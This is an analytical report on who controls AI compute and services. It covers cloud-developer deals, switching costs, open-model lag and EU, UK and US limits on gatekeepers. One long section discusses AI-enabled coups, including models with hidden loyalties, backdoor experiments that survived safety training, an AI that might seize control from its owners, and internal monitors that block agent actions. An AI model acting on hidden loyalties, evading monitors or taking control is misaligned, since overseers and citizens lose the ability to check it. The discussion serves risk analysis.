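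One cloud company wrote in an internal document that if its partner ran out of money, it could resell the computing capacity meant for that partner or use it itself. The developer had no such protection if the cloud company did not meet its needs. In at least one partnership, the developer effectively could not release a new model through its own interface before it was available on its partner's cloud. This would make it harder for the developer to win customers directly and depend less on the partner.

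At least one cloud company publicly denied that its investment and its cloud contract were linked, although internal documents suggested that several companies saw the two as linked. The FTC staff did not assess whether anyone had broken the law. Commissioners Andrew N. Ferguson and Melissa Holyoak dissented from part of the report in the *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025), which Holyoak joined.

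The deals have since become less exclusive and much larger. OpenAI, which used to rely on Microsoft alone, now also rents from Oracle and CoreWeave, while Anthropic rents from Amazon, Google and SpaceX. OpenAI also renegotiated its terms with Microsoft in April 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. But OpenAI has committed another $250 billion to Microsoft's cloud, and Anthropic ordered $10 billion and then $11 billion of Google's chips, according to Oman Observer's *Amazon and Google Eat Into Nvidia’s AI Chip Supremacy*. Amazon and Google are Anthropic's two largest investors.

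A large developer with three suppliers can survive losing one, though it might have to turn users away for months. A cloud company that cut it off would lose a huge customer and reduce the value of its own shares in the developer, so it is more likely to use its position to get better terms. Small developers have less protection, because a cloud company that owns none of their shares loses very little by refusing them.

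### What an open model four months behind can replace

In 2026 Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models trailed the best closed models by about four months. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, put the gap at four to seven months for cyber tasks.

How much this matters to a customer depends on how long AI has been able to do the task the customer needs. If the best closed models learned to read scanned invoices reliably ten months ago, an open model can probably do it now. A security team that relies on something closed models learned to do only a month ago would have to wait about three months for an open model to match it, or three to six months by the Institute's estimate. These are averages, so an open model might take much longer to catch up on an unusual task, such as reading handwritten Portuguese medical notes.

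Customers who are cut off also need enough chips to run the best open model. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so holding one copy takes 13 chips, and a company would probably use two eight-chip servers. A small firm could rent those 16 chips or pay someone else to run the model. A business with enough traffic for fifty copies would need 800 chips. If its parent company were in Shenzhen, renting that many would exceed the 12 million TPP threshold in the US remote-access rule.

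China has some of the world's most popular open models but too few chips, so a Chinese developer can publish an excellent model and still be unable to run it for everyone who wants it. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has access to about an eighth of the world's AI compute, including capacity that Chinese companies rent through the cloud. Smuggled chips may make up a third of China's total, according to Epoch.

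Buying more chips doesn't solve the problem immediately either. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (2026) argues that plans for independence often treat computing infrastructure as unlimited and interchangeable, when it depends on local power, cooling and network connections. A government that receives 50,000 chips before its power station is ready has to store them until it is.

Customers can find a substitute more easily when a developer withdraws a model than when they lose access to chips. If Anthropic withdrew all its models, the chips that ran them would still be in its suppliers' data centres. If half of Anthropic's 1.2 million H100-equivalents were serving users, which was roughly OpenAI's proportion in 2025, the suppliers could use those 600,000 to run other models for the same customers. But if a cloud company closes a customer's account, the customer has to find chips that nobody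 else is using.

### What it takes to move

Moving the data is usually the easy part. Suppose a company has 500 terabytes in one cloud and a connection that carries 10 gigabits a second. The transfer would take about four and a half days, and at five cents a gigabyte, the egress fee for taking the data out would be $25,000. Unit 8200 reportedly moved up to 16 times as much data within days.

Adapting software takes longer, and how much longer depends on what the customer was renting. A company that sends questions to a hosted model can connect its program to another developer's interface, adjust its instructions and test the answers. A company that trains its own models may have to rewrite the code that controls its chips, because Nvidia's CUDA software works only with Nvidia's chips and Amazon's Neuron only with Amazon's.

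OpenAI announced in July 2019 that it would move its services to Microsoft's cloud. According to the FTC staff report, a note in OpenAI's public code suggests that the move was still under way in December 2020, 17 months later. One note is weak evidence, and a company that had been cut off would presumably move faster.

Banks, hospitals and government departments also have to approve a new supplier. They need to know where it stores data, who can read that data and how often the model makes mistakes, and several committees may have to sign off. Extra money can speed up testing, but approval may still have to wait for a committee that meets once a month.

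A customer that leaves during a long contract may have to pay for both the old service and the new one. But the contract also protects the customer, because the provider may not be able to raise prices or cancel until it ends. A customer on a monthly plan can leave at any time, but the provider can usually end the service just as quickly.

Finally, the new supplier may have no spare capacity. In late 2023 developers reported waiting several months to rent AI chips from the major clouds. One cloud company admitted internally that it couldn't serve a growing number of start-ups that needed chips for short periods and couldn't sign long contracts. Established customers with long contracts were therefore better placed to get chips than a company that had just lost its supplier.

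Shortages of memory and packaging have limited how quickly the supply of AI chips can grow. The chips need high-bandwidth memory, which is very fast and comes mostly from three companies, and advanced packaging, which joins the memory to the processor. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used more than 90% of the world's supply of both in 2025, but only about 12% of advanced processor production. A new chip designer would probably find it easier to get processors made than to get memory for them. Nvidia's four or five largest customers also account for about half of its data-centre revenue, according to Epoch AI, and other buyers compete for the remaining chips.

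The computing capacity of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, so a customer who can't find chips now may find them next year. But demand has grown too, and in November 2026 Epoch said it still exceeded supply.

### Two customers lose the same model

Suppose a software firm and a bank use the same model, and the developer cuts off both without notice. The figures here are invented, and days are working days unless stated otherwise.

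The software firm has revenue of $1.5 million a year, or about $6,000 a day. Its product uses the model to sort invoices. While the feature is down, refunds and cancellations cost the firm $3,000 a day. Two engineers, at $600 a day each, need four days to connect and test another model.

4 × $3,000 + 2 × 4 × $600 = $16,800

The bank has revenue of $2 billion a year and uses the model to check 4,000 mortgage documents a day. Without it, employees have to check each document by hand, which takes 15 minutes at $40 an hour. That comes to $10 a document, or $40,000 a day. Reviewing, testing and approving a replacement takes the bank 120 days, or almost six months, and costs $2 million.

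120 × $40,000 + $2,000,000 = $6.8 million

The bank loses about 400 times as much as the software firm, although its loss is a smaller share of annual revenue (0.3% versus 1.1%). These losses also measure the developer's leverage. If the developer threatened to cut off both customers, it could demand up to $6.8 million from the bank, but only $16,800 from the software firm, before leaving became cheaper than paying to keep the model.

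Notice and spare capacity change the results:

| Situation | Software firm's loss | Bank's loss |
|---|---|---|
| No notice | $16,800 | $6.8 million |
| 76 calendar days' notice, as OpenAI gave Cursor | $4,800 | $4.6 million |
| No notice, and no capacity elsewhere for 60 days | $184,800 | $6.8 million |

With 76 calendar days' notice, or about 54 working days, the software firm can switch before the service stops, and its only cost is its engineers' pay. The bank still has to check documents by hand for 66 days.

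A shortage of capacity has the opposite effect. The software firm now loses 12% of its annual revenue, which could bankrupt it if it has little cash. The bank loses nothing extra, because it can wait for capacity while its committees decide.

The bank could protect itself by approving a second model in advance. Suppose this costs $300,000 a year and lets the bank switch in five days, with $100,000 of work at the time of the switch. A cutoff would then cost $300,000 instead of $6.8 million, a saving of $6.5 million. The standby is worthwhile if the bank thinks the chance of a cutoff is above about 5% a year. If the model screened millions of payments for fraud, employees couldn't do the work by hand, so even a small chance of losing it would justify a standby.

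### Where the power to exclude is strong

A customer who loses access to one of several similar models can usually replace it quickly, so most developers have little power over most ordinary users. They have more power over customers who need official approval or who use a capability that other models don't yet have.

| Who loses what | Likely time to a usable substitute | Power to exclude |
|---|---|---|
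| A small firm loses one ordinary text model | Days, if there is spare capacity | Weak |
| A bank or hospital loses an approved model | Months, unless it has a standby | Strong until it approves another |
| A security team loses the newest hacking model | Up to four to seven months for an open model | Strong but temporary |
| A developer loses a large cluster | Probably months, longer in a shortage | Strong |
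| A Chinese company loses access to advanced American chips | Probably years | Strong and lasting |

These are rough judgments, and the last is the most uncertain because smuggling chips and renting them abroad weaken the controls. Chinese companies may also learn to do more with slower chips. But Huawei seems unlikely to make up the shortfall soon. Epoch estimates that without access to foreign memory, Huawei's output of AI compute could fall to around 1% of Nvidia's by 2028. A messaging platform such as WhatsApp is also hard to replace, because so many people already use it.

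The table covers the case where customers lose only one supplier, as they did when the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. A German bank that had approved Claude and GPT as substitutes for each other would lose both if the government cut off all foreigners. Buying a "sovereign" AI service might not help. Stanford HAI found that such offers from Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI often rearranged a customer's dependence on these companies without ending it.

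## Could control of compute give a small group lasting rule?

Some researchers fear that advanced AI could eventually let a few people take over a country and keep control of it. This goes beyond the power to cut off both of a German bank's American models, which would seriously harm the bank but wouldn't give anyone control of Germany. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar make this argument in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Davidson, who works at the research institute Forethought, studies how quickly AI might improve and how people might use it to stage a coup, according to AXRP's interview with him, *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025).

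### Why fewer helpers could matter

Seizing power illegally usually requires the cooperation of soldiers, police and officials, any of whom may refuse or raise the alarm. In August 1991 senior Soviet officials tried to remove Mikhail Gorbachev, but some of their forces would not storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that advanced AI could weaken this protection by doing the work of the people who might have refused.

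Suppose each helper has a 1% chance of refusing, whatever the others do. The chance that everyone goes along falls quickly as the group grows:

| Helpers needed | Chance that nobody refuses |
|---|---|
| 10 | 90% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 1,000 | 0.004% |

People don't really decide independently whether to go along with a plot. Soldiers often wait to see which side is winning, so one refusal can lead to hundreds, and a plot that looks certain to succeed can attract people who dislike it. But a plot that needs ten people still has fewer ways to fail than one that needs a thousand.

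One of Anthropic's scenarios is a peaceful version of the same change. People still choose the direction of research, but a company of 100 can do the work of 100,000, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. Such a company might cure diseases, but it would also have far fewer employees who could refuse an illegal order or tell a journalist about it.

### Three risk factors

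Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar name three things that would make a coup easier. The first is an AI workforce loyal to an organisation's leaders. A civil servant who receives an illegal order can resign, leak it or ask a lawyer. If AI systems replace the civil servants, and their developer has built them to obey whoever is in charge, there may be nobody to resist the order. Developers could train models to refuse illegal orders from anyone, but somebody would then have to decide what the models refuse, which was one issue in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon.

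AI systems could also have hidden loyalties. A model might seem to serve its users while secretly favouring the person who had it trained, and many organisations could adopt it without noticing. In 2024 Anthropic researchers trained models to misbehave when they saw a particular cue, and the behaviour survived standard safety training. That behaviour was simple, though. It would be much harder to create a loyalty that guided a model undetected through months of complicated work, and there is no publicly known case of one.

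The third risk factor is exclusive access to powerful capabilities. If a few people have AI that is far better than everyone else's at planning, research or hacking, courts, journalists and rival officials can't use equally good AI to spot a plot or respond to it. Exclusive access also makes a hidden loyalty harder to find, because fewer outsiders can examine the model.

### What compute adds

AI models need chips to run, so compute limits how many AI workers a group can run, and whoever controls the chips can decide whose workers run. The same rough estimate that put a 760-chip cluster's capacity at 60 million answers a day implies that one H100 could produce about 500 word fragments a second. An agent running nonstop at 50 fragments a second would need a tenth of a chip.

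On those assumptions, the 760 H100s allowed by the US remote-access rule could run about 7,600 agents. Half of the compute Anthropic used at the end of 2025, or about 600,000 H100-equivalents, could run 6 million. Larger models, or agents that spend most of their time reading long documents, might need ten times as many chips per agent, which would cut the 6 million to 600,000. Agents may also fail at jobs that a new recruit would find easy, so one agent is not equivalent to one employee.

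A group that wanted to replace a whole government's staff with AI agents would need very large data centres, which are hard to hide. If it diverted that capacity from a company's ordinary business, customers would lose service and the compute provider would probably ask why. A plan that needed only a few thousand agents would be less conspicuous. Monitoring compute therefore protects better against a plot that depends on an enormous workforce than against one that depends on a single exceptional capability.

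### A company, a president or no coup at all

The leaders of an AI company would start with the best technical access, because they decide how to train a model and can use it before anyone else. But they have no army and no legal right to govern, and most developers run their models in data centres that belong to a few larger companies. Google owns its data centres and so depends less on suppliers, but the US government could still give it orders. In June 2026 the Commerce Department got Anthropic to switch off its two best models within a day. A company that wanted to overthrow a government would have to succeed before officials understood what it was doing.

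Unlike a company, a head of government lawfully commands the army and police, but they may not obey an unlawful order. On 3 December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Lawmakers got inside and voted against the decree within hours. The Constitutional Court later said the quick vote was possible because citizens resisted and soldiers and police carried out their orders half-heartedly. An AI system built only to obey the president would have carried out its orders without that reluctance. A coup by a head of government seems more plausible than a company takeover because the leader already has most of what a coup needs.

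Lasting rule might also come from gradual dependence, without a plot. Ministries, banks and hospitals could adopt AI from the same few suppliers, dismiss the staff who used to do the work and lose the ability to go back. A bank that loses its AI model today can pay people to check mortgage documents by hand until it approves a replacement, but in fifteen years it may not employ anyone who knows how. The suppliers would then decide more and more of what these institutions could do by setting the terms of use, and citizens would have no obvious moment to protest because nobody had broken a law.

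Compute suppliers can turn other people's dependence on them into rule only if they can use it to control the people who are supposed to oversee them, such as legislators and judges. Suppliers that compete with each other might never gain that control. A government could also take over a supplier that became too important, which would give the supplier's power to whoever runs the government.

### How far ahead the private models are

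Developers have better models than the public, at least for short periods. In May 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model disproved the Erdős unit-distance conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, according to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. The company then announced ten more results, each of which solved or made substantial progress on a long-standing problem. On 1 August, Willison (2026) quoted OpenAI as saying that "an internal version of Astra" had produced them for less than $2,000 each. Astra came out about a month later, according to Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026). In October, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts from a model it had not yet released, alongside its *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

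The results may make the private models look more reliable than they are. Willison noted that OpenAI did not say how many problems it had spent $2,000 on without solving them. If it had tried 200 problems, the ten successes would have cost up to $400,000 rather than $20,000. OpenAI also warned that some of the October results could contain errors, because a computer had not checked every proof.

Even if all the proofs are right, mathematical ability is only indirect evidence of whether a model could help with a coup. A model that can settle a question in geometry may be no better than a competent official at predicting how a general will react. OpenAI also published the work, which showed competitors and governments roughly what its private model could do, whereas a group planning a coup would presumably keep its model's abilities secret.

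A developer can also use its models on a scale that few customers could afford. Raj reported in *AI is now building AI* that in August 2026 about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at any given time on Anthropic's busiest internal platform. An automated monitor checked every action before an agent carried it out. In a sample of more than a billion agent decisions, it blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 21,000 in all. The system also flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week, and people reviewed about 50 of them.

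These checks help managers find agents that do something the company has forbidden. They would be less useful if the managers themselves gave an improper order, because managers can change the monitor. Outsiders know these figures only because Anthropic chose to publish them, though it says it will bring in independent evaluators.

### How long a lead lasts

Exclusive access would be more dangerous if one developer stayed ahead for years. Epoch AI combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 had the highest score for about a year after March 2023, and no model has led for as long since. The top position changed hands 17 times from February 2024, when Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4, to June 2026. The median stay at the top was about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*.

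This is good evidence that no one model keeps the lead for long, but weaker evidence that no company does, because a company can replace its own leading model with a better one. The scores and release dates in Epoch's table suggest that OpenAI had the highest-scoring public model from August 2025 to early June 2026, except for about three weeks when Google's Gemini 3 Pro led. According to Globaia, a website that uses Epoch's data, the lead has passed from one company to another 12 times since GPT-4's release.

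OpenAI's lead was often tiny. On 5 February 2026, OpenAI released a model that scored 155.85 and Anthropic released one that scored 155.55. Epoch's margin of error is several points, so the two were practically tied. A company in OpenAI's position could expect its competitors to have nearly the same capabilities, and those competitors could help a government respond to anything the company tried.

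That reassurance doesn't apply to a head of government. Epoch AI found that every model to lead the index since 2023 came from the United States, and that Chinese models trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven. The lead passes between OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, but all three are subject to orders from the US government. A president who could make them cooperate would have every leading model at once. Everyone else would still have access to the best open-weight models, but Epoch AI puts those eight points behind on average, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

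The index also can't rank a model that Epoch has no scores for. A developer that keeps its best model private could be further ahead than it looks. It would give up revenue, and its competitors might have private models too, but the public ranking can't show who is ahead when private models are counted.

### Is AI research self-sustaining yet?

A lead of a few weeks probably wouldn't help anyone defeat a government, but it might if AI research became self-sustaining, with each model building a better successor without human help. Suppose one developer is two months ahead of another. If AI doubles the leader's research speed while the other developer's stays the same, after six months the leader is ahead by eight months of the other's work. If both double their speed, the second developer needs only one month to reach the leader's starting point. So the danger comes from one group automating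 its research well before the others do.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this process, usually called recursive self-improvement, hasn't happened and isn't inevitable. Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development by August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, according to Raj. Leading means that Claude does most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervises. Claude was not fully autonomous in any area Anthropic measured.

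METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. The report relied partly on a staff survey, which METR criticised for its small sample and its coarse, poorly framed questions. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility of research speeding up greatly before AI did all of it. In that case, a lead could grow while people were still supervising the research. Globaia says a later METR study inside Anthropic found research moving at about twice its earlier pace, mostly because of AI, though the AI was not working autonomously. This second-hand account needs confirming.

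Researchers also disagree about how much overall progress speeds up when employees work faster. Anthropic estimated that doubling its overall progress would take roughly ten times the productivity gain it had observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* interprets this as an employee speed-up of about 40 times, but offers a guess that about five times would be enough.

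A simple model helps to explain how they could be so far apart. Suppose staff work takes up a share *s* of a project, waiting for experiments takes up the rest, and AI makes the staff *k* times as fast. The project then takes

(1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*

of its original time. If doubling the speed takes a *k* of 5, staff work must be about 63% of the project. If it takes a *k* of 40, the share is about 51%. Neither side necessarily reasons this way, but a modest disagreement about how researchers spend their time can produce an eightfold disagreement about what AI has to achieve.

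A developer with a capable model but little compute might struggle to turn a short lead into a long one, because experiments still have to run on chips. If staff work takes up less than half of a project's time, speeding up that work alone can't double the project's pace. More chips, or experiments that need fewer of them, would then help more than better AI researchers.

Outsiders have trouble checking any of this. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, concludes that an extreme acceleration may be difficult to detect or rule out in advance, and that the evidence comes almost entirely from patchy, voluntary company releases. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes measures that would help, such as the share of a developer's research budget spent on capital and whether oversight keeps up with the research. Anthropic has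 reported that about 6% of its research compute went to safety work in a sample week in July. It cautions that compute is an imperfect measure, because safety research can take a lot of staff time without using many chips.

### Soldiers, electricity, chips and consent

Even a group with much better AI would need more than software to rule a country, because software can't occupy a parliament or arrest a judge. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that armed forces may come to rely on AI, in which case whoever controls the AI could direct weapons without persuading soldiers. This is a serious reason to be careful about automating armies. But the danger depends on machines that can do most of a soldier's job, and for now armed forces rely on people who can refuse orders.

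Data centres need a great deal of electricity, and somebody outside the group can usually cut it off. This is a good reason to doubt that a company could take over, though a weaker one if the company owns a power station. It hardly applies to a head of government, who may be able to give orders to the grid operator. People still have to maintain the power lines and deliver the fuel, and they could strike.

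Chips are a bigger problem for lasting rule than for seizing power. For a few months, a group could rely on the chips it already had, but it would eventually need replacements, and those depend on TSMC and ASML. If other countries cut it off and a tenth of its chips failed every year, it would have 59% of its original compute after five years. If compute elsewhere doubled every year, the rest of the world would by then have 32 times as much as it started with. The group could try to build its own supply chain, and AI might speed up the work, but Huawei's difficulties suggest that this would be slow. Getting replacements would be easier if other governments kept trading with the group, as they often do with dictatorships.

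Finally, rulers have usually needed people to work, pay taxes and obey. If AI did most of the work, a government could get its income from data centres and depend less on its citizens' cooperation, much as some oil-rich governments can keep taxes low and ignore demands for a vote. AI could also make it cheaper to watch everyone. An AI workforce wouldn't retire or change sides as the ruler grew old, so supporters of this argument think such a government could last unusually long. But the argument assumes that AI can grow food, repair pipes and care for the sick, and those jobs will probably take much longer to automate than office work.

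The group would also have to trust its AI. A system powerful enough to take over a country for its owners might also be able to take control from them, and the owners would have removed many of the people who could have stopped it. That gives a selfish plotter a reason to hesitate, though people who want power badly enough may persuade themselves that their own system is safe.

### Which links are real so far

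| Link in the argument | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Developers use better models than the public can | Observed | Leads of weeks or months, mostly reported by the developers |
| One company runs tens of thousands of AI workers | Observed | Anthropic's figure of 30,000 |
| Some users can't refuse a gatekeeper's terms | Observed | Start-ups that relied on WhatsApp, until regulators acted |
| AI replaces most staff in large organisations | Extrapolated | Growing use in AI research, where people still supervise |
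| A short lead becomes a decisive one | Extrapolated, disputed | Faster research, but no self-sustaining process |
| An AI system secretly serves one person | Conjecture | Only simple hidden behaviours in experiments |
| AI replaces soldiers who might refuse | Conjecture | Depends on machines that can do most of their work |
| A small group rules for decades without much human help | Conjecture | No example |

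A company takeover would require nearly all of the uncertain links to hold and the government to react too late. A head of government could do without a decisive lead over other countries, because controlling the AI that his own officials and soldiers use might be enough. Gradual dependence requires the least new technology, but the idea that setting terms for customers could lead to ruling citizens is still conjecture. Compute matters to all three routes because it limits the size of the AI workforce, and a group that controlled the compute would still need a steady supply of electricity and replacement chips.

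## Do existing limits restrain the gatekeepers?

Nobody yet controls enough compute to rule a country, but gatekeepers already decide who may use AI services, and several laws and promises are meant to stop them from abusing that power. These limits matter most to those who have lost or been refused a service, such as a hospital whose account was closed or a researcher turned away by a developer. Five questions help in judging what each limit would do for them.

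1. Are the criteria for the decision published?
2. Does the gatekeeper have to give notice?
3. Can the person affected appeal?
4. Is the reviewer independent of the gatekeeper?
5. Can the service come back in time to matter?

### The EU's AI Act and Data Act

Article 91 of the AI Act lets the European Commission demand documents and other information from the developer of a general-purpose model. If that information doesn't show whether the developer is complying, or if the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 lets its AI Office evaluate the model. The office can ask for access to the model through the developer's interface, or to its source code, and can appoint independent experts to do the evaluation.

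The developer gets reasonable protection. A request for access must give its legal basis, purpose, reasons and deadline, and the developer can challenge a decision in the EU courts. If the developer refuses to cooperate, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has had this power only since 2 August 2026.

The hospital gets much less. Companies that build on a model can complain that its developer has broken the act, but turning a customer away doesn't break it. The Commission can order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, but that would leave the hospital with fewer models to choose from. The act therefore mainly limits developers' secrecy.

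The EU's limits on AI developers have gaps. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, says the EU's code of practice asks developers to give outside evaluators "appropriate access" but doesn't define the term. It adds that developers are reluctant to open their models to the AI Office because the office is also their regulator.

The Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, is more useful to a customer who wants to leave. A cloud contract can't require more than two months' notice of a switch. The provider then normally has 30 days to complete it, or up to seven months if it shows that a faster move isn't technically feasible, and must keep the service running in the meantime. From 12 January 2027 the provider can't charge for the switch at all, so a customer moving 500 terabytes would no longer pay a fee of about $25,000.

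But that fee was never the main obstacle to switching. A bank that needs 120 working days to approve a new model will still need that long when the transfer is free. The customer can take its data but not the provider's model. The switching rules also don't stop a provider from ending the contract, so they are much more useful to a hospital that dislikes its provider's new terms than to one whose provider has just closed its account.

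### The Digital Markets Act and the two largest clouds

On 18 November 2025, the European Commission began investigating Amazon's AWS and Microsoft's Azure under the Digital Markets Act. In June 2026 it reached the preliminary view that both should be designated "gatekeepers" although neither meets the act's size thresholds, according to The Brussels Times' *EU warns Amazon, Microsoft cloud dominance could hamper competition*. The Commission pointed to high switching costs and found that AI tools and partnerships had become a "decisive factor" when customers choose a cloud.

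The Commission had hoped to finish the case within 12 months, according to Slaughter and May's *Competition and Regulatory Newsletter*. In October it planned to decide in November, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Stan (2026) in *EU set to name AWS and Azure DMA gatekeepers in November*. In early December the decision was still a few weeks away, according to TechRadar's *Amazon and Microsoft might soon be forced to significantly change*. The companies would have six months to comply after the decision, so if the Commission decides by the end of December, the duties will take effect around the end of June 2027, more than 19 months after it opened the case.

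Designation would address one real danger, because the DMA forbids gatekeepers to use their business customers' private data to compete with them. For example, a designated cloud company could not lawfully study a start-up's traffic records to plan its own assistant. The act also limits how far gatekeepers can favour their own products and requires their services to work with competitors' products. Fines can reach 10% of worldwide turnover, according to Maruccia's *European Commission moves to designate Amazon and Microsoft as cloud gatekeepers*.

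But the DMA's rule on fair terms of access covers only app stores, search engines and social networks, so a designated AWS could probably still close the start-up's account. That may change, because AWS and Azure are expected to face additional conditions that nobody has yet described, according to a wire report relayed by UA.News' *EU prepares to designate Amazon and Microsoft cloud services as gatekeepers*. A duty to give reasons before closing an account would be a good condition to include. The act also has no category for AI models as such, so designating the two clouds would put no new duties on OpenAI or Anthropic when they sell to customers directly.

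Amazon objects that the burden could make Europe less competitive, and Microsoft objects that the Commission has overlooked the growth of Google's cloud and its Gemini models. Microsoft has a point, since duties that bind only Google's two larger competitors would not help a customer who finds it hard to leave Google. A separate Commission investigation, due to end around May 2027, is examining whether the DMA suits cloud markets.

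The Commission can act faster than this under ordinary competition law, but even its interim order over WhatsApp took nearly five months.

### Competition cases in Britain and the United States

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) investigated cloud services before the Commission did. Its inquiry found in July 2025 that Amazon and Microsoft each received up to 40% of UK spending on cloud services. It recommended that the CMA consider investigating both for "strategic market status", which would let the CMA impose binding rules on them.

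In March 2026 the CMA's board instead accepted voluntary steps, listed in its *Actions on cloud and business software* (2026). Both companies agreed to waive for at least 180 days the fee for taking data out when a customer switches, and to lower it for customers who use several clouds. They also agreed to connect their data centres directly to each other's and to Google's, and to set up a clear process for requests about making their services work together. The CMA's chair, Doug Gurr, who used to run Amazon's UK business, stayed out of the decision.

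Kirkwood's *UK Regulator Probes Microsoft While Backing Voluntary Cloud Rules* (2026) points out that the board departed from its own investigators' recommendation. According to The Stack's *AWS Azure offer data egress sweeteners at the point of a sword*, Simon Hansford of Civo, a smaller cloud company, warned that voluntary commitments are "difficult to enforce", while Kip Meek, who had chaired the inquiry, called the approach sensible and pragmatic. Hansford is partly right, because a customer can sue over a fee waiver in its contract but probably can't sue over a promise to the CMA that clouds will work together better. The CMA's main sanction is to open the formal investigation it put off.

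The waiver also appears to cost the companies little. Switching is extremely rare in the UK cloud market, according to Mondaq's *CMA Decision To Shelve Cloud Services SMS Investigations Raises Questions* (2026), so hardly anyone was paying the fee. In October the CMA concluded that the companies could do more. According to its *Business software and cloud services* (2026), the CMA asked on 19 November for evidence about two technical obstacles to switching: the systems that control who can log in to what, and Kubernetes, which runs applications across many machines.

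The inquiry found that Microsoft charges Amazon and Google much more for some of its business software than it charges customers of its own cloud. By March the CMA had seen no material progress on this, and in May it opened a formal investigation. In October it proposed giving Microsoft's business software strategic market status, and it must decide by 13 February 2027, according to the CMA's *Proposed decision* (2026).

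The remedies could help AI developers as well as cloud providers. According to Macfarlanes' *Windows Of Opportunity* (2026), the CMA is considering whether to require Microsoft to sell this software on fair terms whichever cloud it runs on. It may also require Microsoft to give other companies' AI tools the same functions inside its office software as Copilot, its own assistant. Office software is a deployment channel, much like WhatsApp, and more than twice as many British organisations use Copilot as use any alternative.

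Kirkwood notes that the US Federal Trade Commission under the previous administration began investigating Microsoft's licensing terms. An investigation changes nothing for customers until it ends in a settlement or judgment.

### State laws on large developers

American states have gone further than Congress in regulating the largest AI developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires them to publish a safety framework, report serious incidents to the state and protect employees who raise concerns. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has similar aims. Illinois SB 315 concerns outside audits of large developers, which California's law doesn't require.

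California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. A developer with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in that much in about 26 minutes, so the publicity would probably hurt it more than the penalty. The laws may also face a federal challenge, since President Trump ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to set up a task force to contest state AI laws in court.

Audits and incident reports can show whether a developer keeps to its own safety plan. They are much less useful against unfair refusals, because a developer whose plan lets it drop customers without giving reasons could do so repeatedly and still pass the audit.

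### What the companies have promised

OpenAI's 2018 charter commits it to avoid uses of AI that "unduly concentrate power". Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which describes how the company wants the model to behave, tells Claude to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately. Claude is supposed to consider whether people are gaining power through a fair process, whether courts, elections or a free press can still check them, and whether they are acting openly.

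Unlike every law discussed so far, a rule trained into a model works immediately. If the model refuses to plan an illegal arrest, nobody has to wait for a judge. But the company writes the rule and can train the next model without it. The rule also does little to prevent ordinary exclusion, because a company can close an account without using the model.

Customers can't easily enforce these documents. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it made commitments to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who could act on them. Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. Under Delaware law, shareholders can sue over that balance only if they hold at least 2% of the shares. For companies listed on a stock exchange, $2 million worth is enough if that is less than 2%. A researcher who has been refused access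 doesn't meet either threshold. At Anthropic's valuation of $965 billion, 2% would be $19.3 billion.

Microsoft made a more specific promise to Europe in 2025, after President Trump's tariffs had alarmed European governments. According to RUSI, it said it would go to court if any government ordered it to suspend or stop its cloud operations in Europe. It also said it would write this promise into its contracts with the European Commission and national governments in Europe, which could then presumably sue if Microsoft complied with such an order without challenging it. A customer without that clause, such as a private hospital, would have a weaker case.

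Microsoft promised to contest an order in court, but not to keep serving customers while the court considered it. If the US government ordered Microsoft to cut off a European ministry, the company could sue and still have to comply during the case unless a judge suspended the order. A company can't count on a suspension, since the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic while it heard that case. Microsoft's promise is still useful because most customers could not afford to fight such an order themselves.

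Some developers have also committed to letting independent evaluators work inside the company. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made this commitment in September 2026, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. An evaluator who works inside a company for months can notice things that one who gets a finished model shortly before launch would miss, such as a secret instruction to favour one customer. How much this helps depends largely on the evaluators' contract. If it lets them publish without the company's permission, they can warn regulators and the public. Otherwise, they can do little except resign if the company ignores them.

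### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of oversight:

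- The company monitors its models for dangerous abilities, and for hacking that nobody asked for.
- An internal team checks that the monitoring works.
- An outside auditor or evaluator checks it again.
- An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

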